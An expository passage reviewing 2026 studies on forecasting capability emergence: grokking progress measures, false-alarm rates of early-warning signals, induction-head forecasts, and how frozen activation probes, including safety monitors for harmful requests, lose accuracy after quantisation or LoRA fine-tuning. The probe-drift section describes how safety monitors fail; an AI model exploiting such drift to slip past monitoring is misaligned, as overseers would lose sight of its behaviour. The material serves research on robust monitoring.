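Progress measures built from knowledge of the algorithm should forecast later behaviour better than a general measure of dimension, and in modular addition the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues fell well before accuracy rose. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested whether such measures also predict later improvement on another task. Their network receives two integers from 0 to 47 and decides whether they have the same parity. It fits its training set within a few hundred epochs, then stays near 50% accuracy on new pairs for thousands more.

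The correct rule forms a checkerboard on the 48 × 48 grid of possible inputs. Lin and Wang could therefore isolate the part of the network's output that follows the rule by projecting the output onto

R[i, j] = (−1)^i (−1)^j / 48

They calculated the restricted loss by keeping only this part and the average output, then measuring the error on new pairs. In the four runs they examined, the restricted loss started to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. They also adapted two measures from Barak and colleagues. The first, the distance of the weights from their starting values, levelled off early. The second, the share of the last hidden layer's activity that followed the checkerboard, stayed near zero until the network generalised.

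Each integer's parity would have been no better as a warning. The input marks each integer with a 1 in one of 48 places, so a linear probe could read both parities from the input at any stage of training.

Lin and Wang did find an earlier change by intervening. They saved the full training state at many points on the plateau, raised or lowered the weight decay (the steady pull of the weights towards zero) for 500 epochs, and then continued training as before. Early on the plateau, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent relation to when the network generalised. Later, stronger weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker decay delayed it. This pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before the unaltered network reached 90% accuracy.

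However, to learn how a branch responds, one has to train it until it generalises, and by then the original network could have generalised too. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that something changes during the plateau than as a practical warning.

Lin and Wang selected their runs for a long plateau and a sharp rise. Only 177 of 1,000 initial runs reached 95% accuracy, 105 met all the criteria, and the main analysis used the first 30 of those. This selection suits a study of what happens before a clear transition, but it can't show how often the same pattern appears in a network that never generalises.

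### False alarms

A forecast must also be scored on runs where the capability never appears. The false-alarm rate is the share of these runs in which the alarm still goes off, and the lead time is the number of steps between a correct alarm and the capability appearing. The two must be reported together because a more sensitive alarm usually goes off earlier but is wrong more often.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report all three figures for an alarm on modular addition. At each step they recorded the log-probabilities of the right answers to 100 training examples. They fitted a linear model to recent changes in the distribution of these values and raised an alarm when the linear model's error was unusually large for that run. The test set had five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

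| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times, in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

The error ranked grokking runs above the others with an AUROC of about 0.93, but six of the ten alarms raised by the chosen rule (middle row) were false. On runs with a different set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the transitions. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) adds a fixed minimum to a similar tenfold rule so that noise doesn't set off the alarm when the baseline is near zero.

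False alarms matter more when the event is rare. Suppose a developer monitors many tasks, and the network will learn one in ten of them. If an alarm goes off for 80% of the tasks the network will learn and 50% of the tasks it won't, only about 15% of the alarms will be correct.

Predictions of success based on decodable features are particularly prone to false alarms, since a network can encode a feature without ever answering correctly. A rule that predicted success once parity was decodable would have been wrong every time for Gomezjurado's 12-layer networks with zero accuracy.

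### A forecast with the rules fixed in advance

The most complete test is in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which studies induction. After a sequence such as "A B … A", a network capable of induction predicts B because B followed A earlier. Howe's warning sign was a known part of the mechanism, an attention head that attends to the previous token. The warning came when the head's score reached 0.10, and the event to be forecast was a large, sustained improvement in predicting repeated tokens.

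Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median lead of 975 steps, and the rank correlation between the two times was 0.977. A threshold on the training loss had the same correlation even though it detected the change as it happened, with a median lead of only 50 steps, so a high correlation alone does not show that a signal forecasts the change.

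To estimate the false-alarm rate, Howe trained 15 more networks that couldn't acquire induction. Ten were trained on text without repetitions, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the mechanism. None of the 15 set off the alarm, which rules out a high false-alarm rate, but the true rate could still be up to about 18%.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new runs, predicting that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct for all ten networks with a different width and less repetition, and for nine of ten trained on a different language. Setting the rule beforehand matters because a researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that gives a long lead.

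The rule failed in two later experiments. In the first, Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps prediction even without induction. The attention head then formed in all ten networks that couldn't acquire induction, so the rule gave a false alarm for each. A stricter rule also required an early improvement in the network's output, specifically in predicting repeated tokens. It avoided these false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in the networks that did learn induction.

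In the second experiment, halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the lead, so the fixed interval no longer worked. Across 80 runs, though, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the event, typically 84%. Howe used this to predict that the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and the prediction held in all five runs at a new learning rate.

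These results cover one capability with a well-understood mechanism, in small networks. Howe had less success with grokking. One collection of runs included networks that had formed the right structure but never generalised. These networks showed stronger signs of progress than the successful ones did before generalising, and no alarm could keep the false-alarm rate to 5%. Public checkpoints of large models can't provide the missing evidence, since they usually come from a single run per configuration. All five Pythia series that Howe examined acquired induction after about the same number of training tokens, so there was no variation in timing to predict.

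A similar test of a carry probe would require dozens of networks that learn to add, dozens that can't, and a threshold chosen before the test runs begin. None of the studies of arithmetic probes has done this.

### Does a probe still work at the next checkpoint?

Forecasting from a probe is also difficult because the network changes while the probe stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured this problem in two finished language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Linear probes on the last token of a prompt detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that look similar. Duan froze the probes and tested them at six layers after 12 kinds of model update.

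Some updates only quantised the model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. QLoRA does this on a quantised model.

| Update | Cases | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
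| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning hurt some probes much more than others. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for personal information but only 8% for unsafe requests.

The information was usually still present in the updated models. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes fitted to these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new hidden states to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

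Duan studied updates made after pretraining, but Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same drift in small transformers that were still learning to predict simple stories. The performance of frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of old and new states restored their performance. Rotating the states recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or sheared the feature space.

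The position of the probe may explain some of the drift. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for who wrote a text transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when applied to the text's own tokens. Post-training mostly changed the states after the text, where the model prepares its answer. Duan's probes were applied to the last token of the prompt, where the states may be particularly unstable.

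More complex probes can seem to avoid the problem. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a small transformer on the hidden states of OLMo3-7B to predict whether the model would solve a given problem. A probe fitted at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.75 at the last pretraining checkpoint, compared with 0.78 for one fitted at step 1.4 million. Linear probes averaged only 0.58, even at the checkpoint they were fitted on.

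The probe gives a quick estimate of current performance. It can't forecast later performance because it needs the later checkpoint's hidden states. Much of its stability may also come from detecting easy problems, which tend to stay easy throughout training. When Liu and colleagues damaged the model by adding noise to its weights, the model's success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's prediction fell only from 52% to 46%, missing most of the decline. The probe still ranked the problems about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.76.
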